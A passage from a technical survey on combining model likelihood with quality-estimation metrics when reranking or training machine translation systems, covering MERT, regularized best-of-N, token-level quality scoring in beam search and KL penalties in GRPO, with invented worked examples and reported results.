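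The scores need comparable scales, because log-probabilities may differ by tens of units within a list while QE scores differ by a few hundredths. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated over the whole development set. This doesn't change which rankings are possible, because a different weight can undo any change of scale, but it makes a search easier when the developer tries the same range of values for every weight.

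Standardizing separately for each sentence is riskier, because it gives each sentence a different β. If $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the standard deviations of the QE scores and log-probabilities on one list, and $b$ is the weight on the standardized log-probability relative to the standardized QE score, then the effective weight is

$$\beta=b\,\frac{s_R}{s_L}$$

In the earlier example, the four invented candidates' QE scores have a standard deviation of 0.040, and their log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 12.7. With $b=1$, β is therefore about 0.003, and C, the translation with the missing number, wins. Without the degenerate candidate D, the standard deviations would be 0.025 and 2.4, β would be about 0.010, and the good paraphrase B would win. D doesn't win, but its extreme log-probability reduces the weight on likelihood enough for C to win.

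### Fitting the weights with MERT

To fit the weights, the developer needs a target. This is normally a reference-based metric such as COMET, which can compare each candidate with the human translation in the development set. The best weights are those for which the selected translations have the highest average target score. (Fitting to a learned metric is partly circular when that metric is also the measure of success.)

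Ordinary gradient methods don't work here because a small change in a weight usually leaves every top-ranked translation the same. The average target score therefore stays flat, then jumps when one of those translations is replaced. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the standard solution, MERT. It relies on each candidate's total score changing linearly when only one weight varies.

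As β varies, each candidate's score $R+\beta\log p$ traces a line that starts at its QE score and has its log-probability as the slope. The candidate with the highest line at a given β is selected, so the selection can only change where two lines cross. The table repeats the four earlier candidates and adds three for a second sentence. The last column gives each candidate an invented target score, representing a comparison with a human translation.

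| Sentence | Candidate | log p | QE score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −8 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 | B | −11 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 1 | C | −14 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 1 | D | −40 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 2 | F | −10 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | G | −13 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | H | −16 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The search along β then goes as follows:

1. For each sentence, sort the lines by slope and discard any that are never on top. G is one of these. It beats F only when β is below 0.0067 and beats H only when β is above 0.01, so it never beats both.
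2. Calculate where the remaining lines cross. For the first sentence, these are the ties from the earlier example, at about 0.0133, 0.0067 and 0.0019. For the second, F and H cross at 0.0083.
3. Put the crossings from all sentences in order. Between two neighboring crossings, no winner changes.
4. Go through the intervals, updating the average target score at each crossing, and keep the best interval.

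| β | Winners | Average target score |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.0133 | A, F | 0.81 |
| 0.0083 to 0.0133 | B, F | 0.83 |
| 0.0067 to 0.0083 | B, H | 0.87 |
| 0.0019 to 0.0067 | C, H | 0.78 |
| below 0.0019 | D, H | 0.53 |

The best interval runs from 0.0067 to 0.0083, and a common choice is its midpoint, 0.0075. This is the exact optimum for these lists, found without testing trial values. Dyer (2013), in *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring*, points out that candidates like G need no target score because they can never rank first. This makes slow target metrics practical, and Dyer cites work that even used human judgments as the target.

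When there are several weights, MERT varies one at a time. For each candidate, the other weighted scores add up to a constant, which is the intercept of its line. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) describes a version that finds the best change to each weight separately, makes the change that helps most, and repeats until no change helps.

Each of these searches is exact, but the algorithm can still miss the best overall setting by stopping where changing any one weight makes the result worse, even though changing two together would improve it. Developers therefore start from many random settings. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, also searched in random directions that change several weights at once, which raised BLEU on unseen test sets by 0.1 to 0.6 points.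 Because the starts and directions are random, two runs can give noticeably different weights, so Neubig and Watanabe pass on the advice to repeat the fitting and report the mean and spread.

MERT is more stable in reranking than it was in older statistical systems because a reranker's candidates come from the reference model, whatever the weights are. In the older systems, the weights also guided the search for candidates, so developers had to retranslate the development set after every update. In one of Macherey and colleagues' experiments, BLEU dropped by more than 27 points after the first round because the new weights suited only the old lists of 50 candidates.

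MERT can still overfit because it does not favor moderate weights. It can even give log-probability a negative weight, which rewards improbable text, if that raises the target score on the development set. Macherey and colleagues recommend limiting the range of the weights and adding a small bonus for a weight of exactly zero, which removes features that contribute little. Neubig and Watanabe describe another safeguard, which judges an interval partly by the scores of its neighbors. This helps because a development set of 1,000 sentences can have thousands of crossings, and the best interval may be a very narrow one that scored highest by chance.

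### MERT or grid search

Grid search tries a fixed set of values for each weight and keeps the combination with the best target score, so it can miss a good interval. With only the four values of β from the earlier example (0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001), it would pick 0.01, with an average of 0.83, and miss the interval that reaches 0.87.

For a single β, a finer grid solves this. Once the developer has stored every candidate's log-probability, QE score and target score, testing another value takes only some addition and a comparison. A grid also works for formulas where the total doesn't change linearly with the tuned value, such as dividing the log-probability by a power of the length and tuning that power. MERT's remaining advantage for a single β is that it needs fewer target scores.

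Grid search becomes impractical as the number of features grows. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) tried nine values for each of four weights, or 6,561 combinations. Their method applies the noisy-channel formula to MBR decoding, but the weighted terms come from metric scores instead of model probabilities. A reranker with five features needs a grid of the same size, because multiplying all five weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so only four ratios have to be set. MERT can tune about 20 features in reasonable time. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used it for a noisy-channel reranker with 23.

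That experiment also shows how much the choice of target metric matters. It tuned one set of weights for ordinary BLEU and another for BLEU against paraphrased reference translations. Reranking with these weights moved the two systems further apart on the two metrics, with each system shifting toward the metric it was tuned for.

### The 2022 experiment

The main evidence for a tuned mix of likelihood and learned metrics comes from *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. Its reranker combined the model's log-probability with four quality estimation (QE) metrics. COMET-QE, TransQuest and MBART-QE predict direct assessment scores, and OpenKiwi predicts MQM scores. The researchers fitted the weights with MERT, using COMET as the target in the version they gave to human raters.

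The experiments used two kinds of translation model. The news models were large English–German and English–Russian models from the winning entries at WMT 2019. For these, the reranking weights were fitted on the 2019 test set and evaluated on the 2020 one. The talks models were small English–German and English–French models, each trained on just over 200,000 sentence pairs. Candidates came from nucleus sampling for news and from beam search for talks. The baseline was beam search with a beam size of five.

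Professional translators rated 300 sentences per test set from 1 to 5, seeing all the systems' translations side by side in random order. For the news sets, specialists also marked errors under MQM. Minor, major and critical errors count for 1, 5 and 10 points, and an error-free translation scores 100. The researchers also tested MBR decoding with COMET, both alone and on a shortlist chosen by the tuned reranker. An asterisk marks results significantly better than beam search at the 5% level.

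| Test set and measure | Beam search | COMET-QE alone | Tuned mix | MBR | Tuned mix, then MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German news, MQM | 95.66 | 93.47 | 96.20 | 94.38 | 95.44 |
| Russian news, MQM | 79.78 | 76.25 | 85.97* | 83.65 | 86.78* |
| German news, 1–5 | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.30 |
| Russian news, 1–5 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.72* |
| German talks, 1–5 | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90* | 3.79* | 3.83* |
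| French talks, 1–5 | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05* | 4.05* | 4.09* |

The tuned mix beat both beam search and COMET-QE alone in every row. Its advantage over beam search was significant for both sets of talks and for Russian news under MQM. For German news the advantage was small and not significant on either measure, and the 1-to-5 ratings for Russian news barely differed. The paper marks only significant improvements over beam search, so readers can't tell whether COMET-QE alone was significantly worse than beam search or whether the tuned mix was significantly better than COMET-QE alone.

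In Russian, the tuned mix reduced major errors from 239 to 141 and roughly halved the number of badly chosen words. Critical errors fell only from 49 to 45, so the main benefit there was avoiding the sharp rise that COMET-QE alone had caused. In German, the mix made fewer mistakes with formal and informal address but more in word choice.

The tuned mix had higher COMET scores than COMET-QE alone (0.628 against 0.601 for German news, 0.644 against 0.621 for Russian), yet human raters preferred it. A high COMET score therefore wasn't in itself a sign of exploitation. For German news, COMET-QE alone had lowered BLEU from 36.0 to 29.8, and the tuned mix brought it back up to 34.3.

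### What likelihood contributed

The experiment doesn't establish how much of this improvement came from likelihood. The tuned mix adds three other QE metrics and the log-probability to COMET-QE, and its weights are fitted to human translations. Any of these changes could explain the result. Metrics with different errors can correct one another, just as likelihood can correct a metric.

The results for the single metrics fit that alternative explanation. For German news, reranking by one metric gave COMET scores between 0.562 and 0.601, all well below the 0.628 of the mix, so the metrics may well have complemented each other. Much of the recovery in BLEU could come from the weight on MBART-QE, which already gave a BLEU of 32.9 when used alone, rather than from likelihood, which pulls the choice back toward what beam search would produce. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation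 Reranking* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence for combining several metrics, without mentioning likelihood.

The paper doesn't publish the fitted weights, which would give some indication of how much log-probability contributes. They would still be hard to interpret, because MERT can shift weight between two features that carry similar information with little effect on the target score. A proper test would fit the reranker twice on the same lists, with and without log-probability, and have people rate both sets of translations. Comparing COMET-QE alone with COMET-QE plus log-probability would be even more useful for judging whether likelihood is a safeguard when reranking with a single metric. The paper includes neither comparison.

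There is still reason to expect likelihood to contribute something, because Guerreiro and colleagues found that average log-probability detected hallucinations much better than COMET-QE, one of the four metrics in the mix. Their finding doesn't show how much likelihood adds when the three other QE metrics are present, which probably depends on how often the candidate list contains hallucinations.

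### Rerankers at WMT since 2022

*Adam Mickiewicz University at WMT 2022* (Nowakowski, Pałka and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that used nearly the same method for translation between Ukrainian and Czech. The system generated 250 candidates per sentence, 200 from a combination of four models and 50 from a single model that translated several sentences at a time. The reranker used the log-probability under the combined models and three QE metrics, one from TransQuest and two from COMET, and MERT tuned the weights for COMET. The reranker kept 50 candidates, and MBR decoding with COMET picked the final translation.

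| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian to Czech | 0.907 | 0.987 | 26.4 | 25.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.852 | 0.924 | 24.9 | 24.5 |

This was the largest COMET gain from any component of the system, which ranked first in both directions in the automatic evaluation. But the gain is weak evidence of better translation, because COMET was the target for the weights, the metric for MBR and the measure of success, and the table's scores come from the same development set that the researchers used to fit the weights. The chrF scores hardly changed. Marking names in the input had improved BLEU and chrF but left COMET about the same, which suggests that COMET is not very sensitive to errors in names and that weights fitted to it are unlikely to favor candidates with correct names. Nowakowski and colleagues didn't test the reranker without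 its likelihood feature.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that chose its final translations by pairwise comparison, without a likelihood term or a QE metric. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each translated a text eight times, revising the previous attempt each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the translations in pairs, judging each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the one shown first. After 142 comparisons per text, the system selected the translation with the best win-loss record.

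Before choosing this method, the team compared it with QE metrics on about 200 English paragraphs each for Chinese and Russian. For each paragraph, they took eight translations from different WMT 2025 systems and checked how well each method's ranking agreed with human scores. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Agreement, Chinese | Agreement, Russian | Top choice correct, Chinese | Top choice correct, Russian |
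|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 22.4 | 30.6 | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24, XXL version | 2.3 | 6.4 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| 2022 CometKiwi | 1.6 | 2.2 | 15.2% | 11.0% |

A random choice would find the best of eight translations 12.5% of the time, so the QE metrics were not far above chance. Picking the best translation is harder than catching failures, because many of the eight came from strong systems and human scores for similar translations are noisy. But a reranker for a strong model has a similar task. The test didn't include log-probability, so it provides no evidence that likelihood would have done better.

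Likelihood would also be awkward to use in such a system. Each revision depends on the previous attempt, so the probability the model assigns to it is not the probability of the translation given the source alone. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also split text into different tokens and have different probability distributions, so their log-probabilities aren't on a common scale. A developer could score all the candidates with one separate model, but would then have to run that model too.

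Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, select the candidate with the highest CometKiwi score and use likelihood only to predict which sentences would benefit from a longer candidate list. They generated 1,024 candidates per sentence with four translation models. The lower the average log-probability of a model's default translation, the more COMET tended to rise when the list grew from one candidate to 1,024, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.42. Likelihood had almost no correlation (0.00 to 0.07) with the number of candidates a sentence needed to get most of that gain.

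## Likelihood with a single metric: regularized best-of-N and scoring during decoding

With one metric, the weighted sum reduces to a metric score and a term that favors the reference model's typical output, balanced by a single weight β. Most research on this case concerns chat assistants, where the metric is a reward model, a neural model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) draw N responses from the reference model, add to each reward a term for closeness to that model, and return the response with the highest total. They tested two versions of this term, one based on KL divergence and one on similarity to the other samples.

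### The KL variant is metric score plus log-probability

The KL variant applies the objective of KL-penalized training to a policy that always returns one candidate $y$. Such a policy puts all its probability on $y$, so the KL divergence has only one term:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_y\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=1\cdot\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Subtracting β times the negative log-likelihood under the reference model from the metric score $R$ gives $R+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reranking total from the earlier worked example. Setting β to zero gives plain best-of-N.

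As with soft best-of-N, the added log-probability counts the reference model's likelihood twice. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out the effect for a policy that maximizes $R+\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ minus β times the KL divergence. In the notation used here, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

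An exponent above one acts like a lower sampling temperature by concentrating probability on outputs that were already likely. When γ equals β, odds of 9 to 1 between two translations under the reference model become 81 to 1 before the metric is applied. This helps if the reference model's most likely outputs are good, but hurts if they are too short or empty.

### Closeness to the other samples

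The other variant replaces log-probability with the MBR score, a candidate's average similarity to all the samples:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\Big[R(x,y)+\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}U\big(y,y^{(j)}\big)\Big]$$

For $U$, Jinnai and colleagues used the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. A very large β gives ordinary MBR decoding. They prove that the MBR term also measures the Wasserstein distance from the reference model, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move between outputs to turn one distribution into the other. Here, the distance between two outputs is their dissimilarity. If all the probability is on $y$, the only way to do this is to move $1/N$ of it to each sample, so the Wasserstein distance is the average dissimilarity between $y$ and the samples.

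Jinnai and colleagues prefer this variant partly because KL divergence is hard to estimate from few samples. They cite a proof that any reliable lower bound on it needs a number of samples exponential in its value, or roughly 22,000 at 10 nats. This objection doesn't apply to their own KL variant, because the model gives $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ directly.

The size of the divergences is a more practical problem. For one question about Broadway actors, the divergences of 128 responses ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a standard deviation of 1,039, so even a tiny β can outweigh the reward. But these numbers look too high. If the responses were limited to 256 tokens, as in the main experiments, the largest divergence would average 23 nats per token. With the paper's nucleus sampling settings and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, no sampled token can contribute more than about 13 nats.

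Their other reason is that KL divergence ignores meaning. It treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated outputs, while an embedding model rates them as nearly identical. The same problem arises in translation.

Jinnai and colleagues compared the two terms by correlating each with a response's distance from the center of the samples. The correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85 for average similarity and between 0.04 and 0.10 for log-probability. Part of this difference comes from the method, because they measured distance in the same embedding space as similarity. On German–English translations, the correlation for average similarity was between −0.38 and −0.67, and they don't report one for log-probability.

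### Results for chat assistants

Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt from each of two language models, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Three public reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, were used as the metric, and a stronger one, Eurus, served as a proxy for true quality. The researchers tried values of β from 0.000001 to 20 on 1,000 development prompts and kept the one with the highest Eurus score.

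The best β for the similarity variant was between 0.05 and 2 for the SHP models and 20 for OASST on all three datasets. The difference probably reflects the reward models' score ranges. Since 20 was the largest value tried, the best β for OASST may be higher. In a later check, 10 development prompts were enough to find a nearly optimal β.

With these weights, the similarity variant beat both plain best-of-N and MBR in most settings, while the KL variant's improvement over best-of-N was "marginal". The benefit depended on a poor reward model. When the researchers trained a reward model on 4,000 comparisons with the same labels as the judge's training data, the similarity variant only tied with best-of-N.

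*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested the variants with five reward models, again with Eurus as the judge. The table gives win rates against plain best-of-N, where 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Similarity, AlpacaFarm | Similarity, harmlessness | Similarity, helpfulness | KL, AlpacaFarm | KL, harmlessness | KL, helpfulness |
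|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 50.6 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 47.7 | 48.2 | 44.9 |
| SHP-Large | 50.2 | 62.2 | 52.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 19.9 |
| SHP-XL | 49.0 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 13.9 |
| PairRM | 50.7 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 50.0 |

Most of the similarity variant's gains were small. The largest came with SHP-Large on harmlessness, where the reward model's correlation with the judge was only 0.09. Even a randomly chosen response beat best-of-N in that case (52.7%), which means that much of the gain came from relying less on the reward model. With RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that agreed best with the judge, the similarity term made no difference.

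The KL variant never beat best-of-N, and with the two SHP models it won less often than a random response did. Its tuned β was the smallest value on the grid, 0.0001, in all 15 cases. β = 0 would have scored exactly 50, so even 0.0001 was often too large. If log-probabilities vary by about 1,000, this weight shifts totals by about 0.1, which can outweigh the differences between reward scores when those scores are close together. Log-probabilities of translation candidates differ by tens, so the same weight would change a COMET-based total by only a few thousandths.

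Log-probability mostly measured length, so the KL term mostly favored short answers. The correlation of log-probability with length was between −0.85 and −0.92, while its correlation with the judge's score was between −0.22 and 0.09. Ichihara and colleagues also tried subtracting β divided by the number of tokens, which favors long answers and ignores the model's probabilities. This rule did about as well as the similarity variant, with win rates from 49.9% to 54.8%.

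These results are a reason for caution about summed log-probability in open-ended chat, but they are weak evidence against it in translation, where the source sentence limits how much the length of a reasonable translation can vary. The Guerreiro study also found that average log-probability detected hallucinations. Neither chat paper reports testing the per-token average.

### What the two penalties assume about metric errors

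Ichihara and colleagues also show that a penalized policy maximizes its reward in the worst case over a set of possible metric errors. For the KL penalty, their condition on the errors implies that the metric can overrate an output by at most

$$-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Under that assumption, the reranking total $R+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the lowest quality the candidate could have. In the earlier example with β = 0.01, candidate C, the translation with the missing number, has a score of 0.88 and a log-probability of −14. The metric could be overrating it by up to 0.14, so its worst-case quality is 0.74.

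The similarity penalty instead assumes that the metric makes similar errors on similar texts. This assumption can fail when two translations are identical except that one omits a number. The metric may score one correctly and badly overrate the other.

The theorems apply to policies that sample from a distribution, not to rerankers that return the top candidate. In practice, the sampling version of the KL variant did worse than the top-candidate version in all 15 comparisons. Wang and colleagues also found sampling worse on school math problems. They scored up to 200 answers by a weighted sum of average log-probabilities from four language models, with weights fitted on 200 solved problems. When the weakest model generated the answers, the top answer was correct 62.8% of the time and a sampled answer 60.1%. The gap was only 0.4 points with the strongest model. For the two weakest generators,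 the fitted weight on the generator's own log-probability was negative, because the stronger models' probabilities better indicated which answers were correct.

Other recent work uses different safeguards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning, to best-of-N. It reports that accuracy on school math keeps rising with N, which doesn't happen with plain best-of-N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a regularized version whose performance also doesn't fall as N grows. This version otherwise performs about the same as plain best-of-N and still has a parameter to tune. The paper also argues that plain best-of-N is already optimal by one theoretical measure if N is well chosen.

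### Scoring partial translations during beam search

All these methods choose among finished candidates, so they can't help if every candidate contains the same early error. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives an English–German example in which the source paragraph begins with "Department of Homeland Security", which calls for the German word "Innere". Two correct first tokens, "Inn" and "Inner", split the probability between them, so the wrong lowercase "inn" was the most probable single token. All 25 finished candidates began with an error.

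Koneru and colleagues score partial translations during beam search. Ordinary QE models are unsuitable for this because they are trained on complete translations, so the team added a classifier to Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. For each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the token is good, given only the source and the translation so far.

The training data were MQM annotations. The researchers labeled only the last token of each marked error as bad and left the error's other tokens out of training, because the start of a wrong word can be right. For example, if a translation has "played" where it should have "play", the piece "pla" is fine. On English–German test data, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.17 for average log-probability and 0.41 for a COMET QE model that reads the whole translation.

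The search ranks each partial translation of $n$ tokens by

$$S=\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(y_k\mid y_{<k},x)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log q(\text{good}_k\mid y_{\le k},x)$$

where $p$ is the translation model's probability and $q$ is the classifier's. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ turns this into a quality score plus β times average log-probability, with $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. An α of 0.5 therefore means a β of 1. At each step, every one of five beams proposes its five most probable next tokens, the classifier scores the 25 results, and the search keeps the best. The translation model thus limits the search even when α is small, because a token outside its top five can't enter.

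Decoding again for each value of α would be slow, so Koneru and colleagues reranked finished candidates with different values. They report that values below 1 improved the translations in both language pairs. This shows that adding the QE score to likelihood helps, but it doesn't show whether keeping likelihood improves on the QE score alone. The paper doesn't state which α produced the main results. The check used the same 2023 WMT test sets as those results, so the reported gains may be somewhat optimistic if it guided the choice of α.

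The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a large version of xCOMET, with access to the reference translations.

| Method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 beams | 86.93 | 88.91 |
| 25 finished beams, reranked by xCOMET without references | 87.79 | 89.49 |
| 25 finished beams, reranked by the token classifier | 87.40 | 89.51 |
| Classifier used during beam search | 88.95 | 89.82 |
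| Classifier used during beam search, then xCOMET reranking | 89.08 | 90.00 |

MetricX error scores were also lower than with xCOMET reranking, at 2.12 versus 2.37 in German and 2.26 versus 2.30 in Chinese–English. The German test consisted of paragraphs. When the researchers split them into sentences, the advantage over xCOMET reranking fell from 1.16 points to 0.38, which is consistent with a good candidate among 25 being harder to find for long texts.

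There was no human evaluation, and the results depend on the metric. On XCOMET-XL, the reference-based counterpart of the metric used for reranking, reranking scored slightly higher than the new method on paragraphs (86.56 against 86.36). The classifier, xCOMET and MetricX were all trained on WMT annotations, so some of the gains could come from errors they share.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines token probabilities with rewards for partial outputs. It samples from the combined distribution with sequential Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms, whereas beam search looks for a few high-scoring outputs. The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

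### Choosing between one weight and a tuned mix

The KL variant adds the least computation, but the similarity variant works even when a provider doesn't reveal probabilities. Jinnai and colleagues generated 128 responses in 134 seconds and compared them pairwise using embeddings in 2 seconds. Using COMET instead of embeddings would require 16,384 metric evaluations per sentence.

Scoring during decoding needs memory for a second model and, according to Koneru and colleagues, roughly doubles translation time. It also needs token-level error labels, but labels generated by xCOMET worked almost as well as human ones (88.76 versus 88.95 on English–German).

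A tuned mix needs several QE models, and usually a development set with human translations so that MERT can fit the weights. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, halved the computation for reranking with little loss by stopping the evaluation of weak candidates early. Shorter candidate lists also reduce computation, and with one of the models that Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tested, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates. Long documents are harder because most QE models accept only 512 tokens, as *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) notes.

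The methods also catch different errors. Suppose the four candidates in the earlier example have average similarities of 0.92 (A, faithful), 0.90 (B, paraphrase), 0.91 (C, number missing) and 0.30 (D, degenerate). The similarity variant rejects D at any β above 0.08. But C beats B at every β, since both its metric score and its similarity are higher, and A beats C only when β exceeds 6. Log-probability did better with these candidates, ruling out C at any β above 0.0067. Neither method helps against a mistranslation that appears in most of the samples.

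The token classifier can stop an early error from spreading to every candidate, but it probably misses many omissions, because a missing number leaves no wrong token to label. Averaging also weakens its signal in long texts. A token with a 10% chance of being good lowers the average log-probability by about 0.23 after 10 tokens, but by 0.023 after 100.

For translation, the tuned mix has the strongest support because human ratings favored it. The single-metric studies used other learned models as judges, and neither chat paper tested its reranking method on translation. A developer with only one QE metric could still try the log-probability term with little effort or risk, provided that the grid for β includes zero.

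## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with reranking for English–German and English–French, using COMET and COMET-QE as rewards. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy. Reinforcement learning often gave better results and raised both lexical and neural metrics.

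Recent translation systems mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs less compute. PPO trains a second network to predict a sentence's expected reward. GRPO instead translates the sentence several times and uses the average score as the estimate.

### One training step

With a metric reward and a KL penalty, a GRPO step goes like this:

1. The policy samples a group of translations of one source sentence, often between 4 and 16.
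2. The metric scores each translation.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the translation's advantage.
4. The algorithm estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference model on the same translations and adds β times the estimate to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes.
5. One update then changes the model's parameters. It makes translations with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, while the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

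In symbols, the advantage of translation $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy samples four translations from the earlier invented example: A (faithful) twice, B (a good paraphrase) once and C (number missing) once. Their mean score is 0.845 and the standard deviation is 0.026.

| Sample | QE score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | −0.96 |
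| A | 0.82 | −0.96 |
| B | 0.86 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.88 | +1.35 |

The update raises C's probability the most and lowers A's, although A is a correct translation. Only the penalty counteracts this, because the advantages depend entirely on the metric.

GRPO also limits step size, as PPO does, by clipping the ratio of an output's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio exceeds 1.2 (a common setting) for an output with a positive advantage, raising it further does not improve the training objective. Clipping limits each update but not the total drift. An output that became 20% more probable in each of 100 updates would end up about 80 million times as probable as at the start. The KL penalty, by contrast, always compares the policy with the same fixed model.

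That comparison requires the reference model's probability for every sampled token, which normally means keeping a second model in memory. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) avoids the second model by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters. Switching the adapters off gives the reference model.

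### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Computing the KL divergence exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible output, so training code estimates it from sampled outputs. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, whose average over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence by definition.

A developer can put this estimate in the reward or in the loss. If it goes in the reward, the code subtracts β times the log-ratio from the metric score and treats the result as a fixed number. If it goes in the loss, as in standard GRPO, the code differentiates the estimate with respect to the model's parameters.

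The two placements have different effects. The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio of each output and through how often each output occurs. Differentiating the estimate in the loss accounts only for the first, and for the log-ratio this part averages to zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

A log-ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but a log-ratio in the loss adds noise and no penalty. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) tried the loss version on a small problem where the only goal was to reduce the divergence, and the divergence increased.

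### The common estimator

Most GRPO code uses a different estimate. With $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, the reference model's probability over the policy's, it is

$$r-\log r-1$$

The average of $r$ over the policy's outputs is 1, so $r-1$ averages to zero and the expression still averages to the KL divergence. The expression is also never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. In the earlier example, the reference gives the two possible translations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5. The log-ratios are −0.59 and 1.61, while the new estimates are 0.21 and 0.81. Both pairs average 0.51.

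As a measurement, this is an improvement. As a loss, it has an odd effect. Tang and Munos show that differentiating it gives the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two distributions swapped. All of the restraint comes from the $r-1$ term, which was there only to reduce noise. The best policy is then no longer the $\pi^{*}$ derived earlier but

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)}$$

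where λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

If the four earlier candidates were the only possible outputs, this formula would give 91% of the probability to D, the degenerate text, at β = 0.01. Under $\pi^{*}$, D is billions of times less probable than B. The swapped divergence heavily penalizes giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the reference model, but it barely penalizes giving probability to outputs that are extremely unlikely under it. Training could reach D only in stages, but this penalty would do little to stop it.

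Each entry in the table, multiplied by β, is how strongly that version pushes down the log-probability of a single sampled output, before subtracting any group mean. Negative entries push it up. The last column covers a variant with $r$ inverted.

| Policy probability / reference probability | Log-ratio in reward | r − log r − 1 in loss | r − log r − 1 in reward | Inverted r, in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
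| 0.01 | −4.6 | −99 | 94 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 999 |

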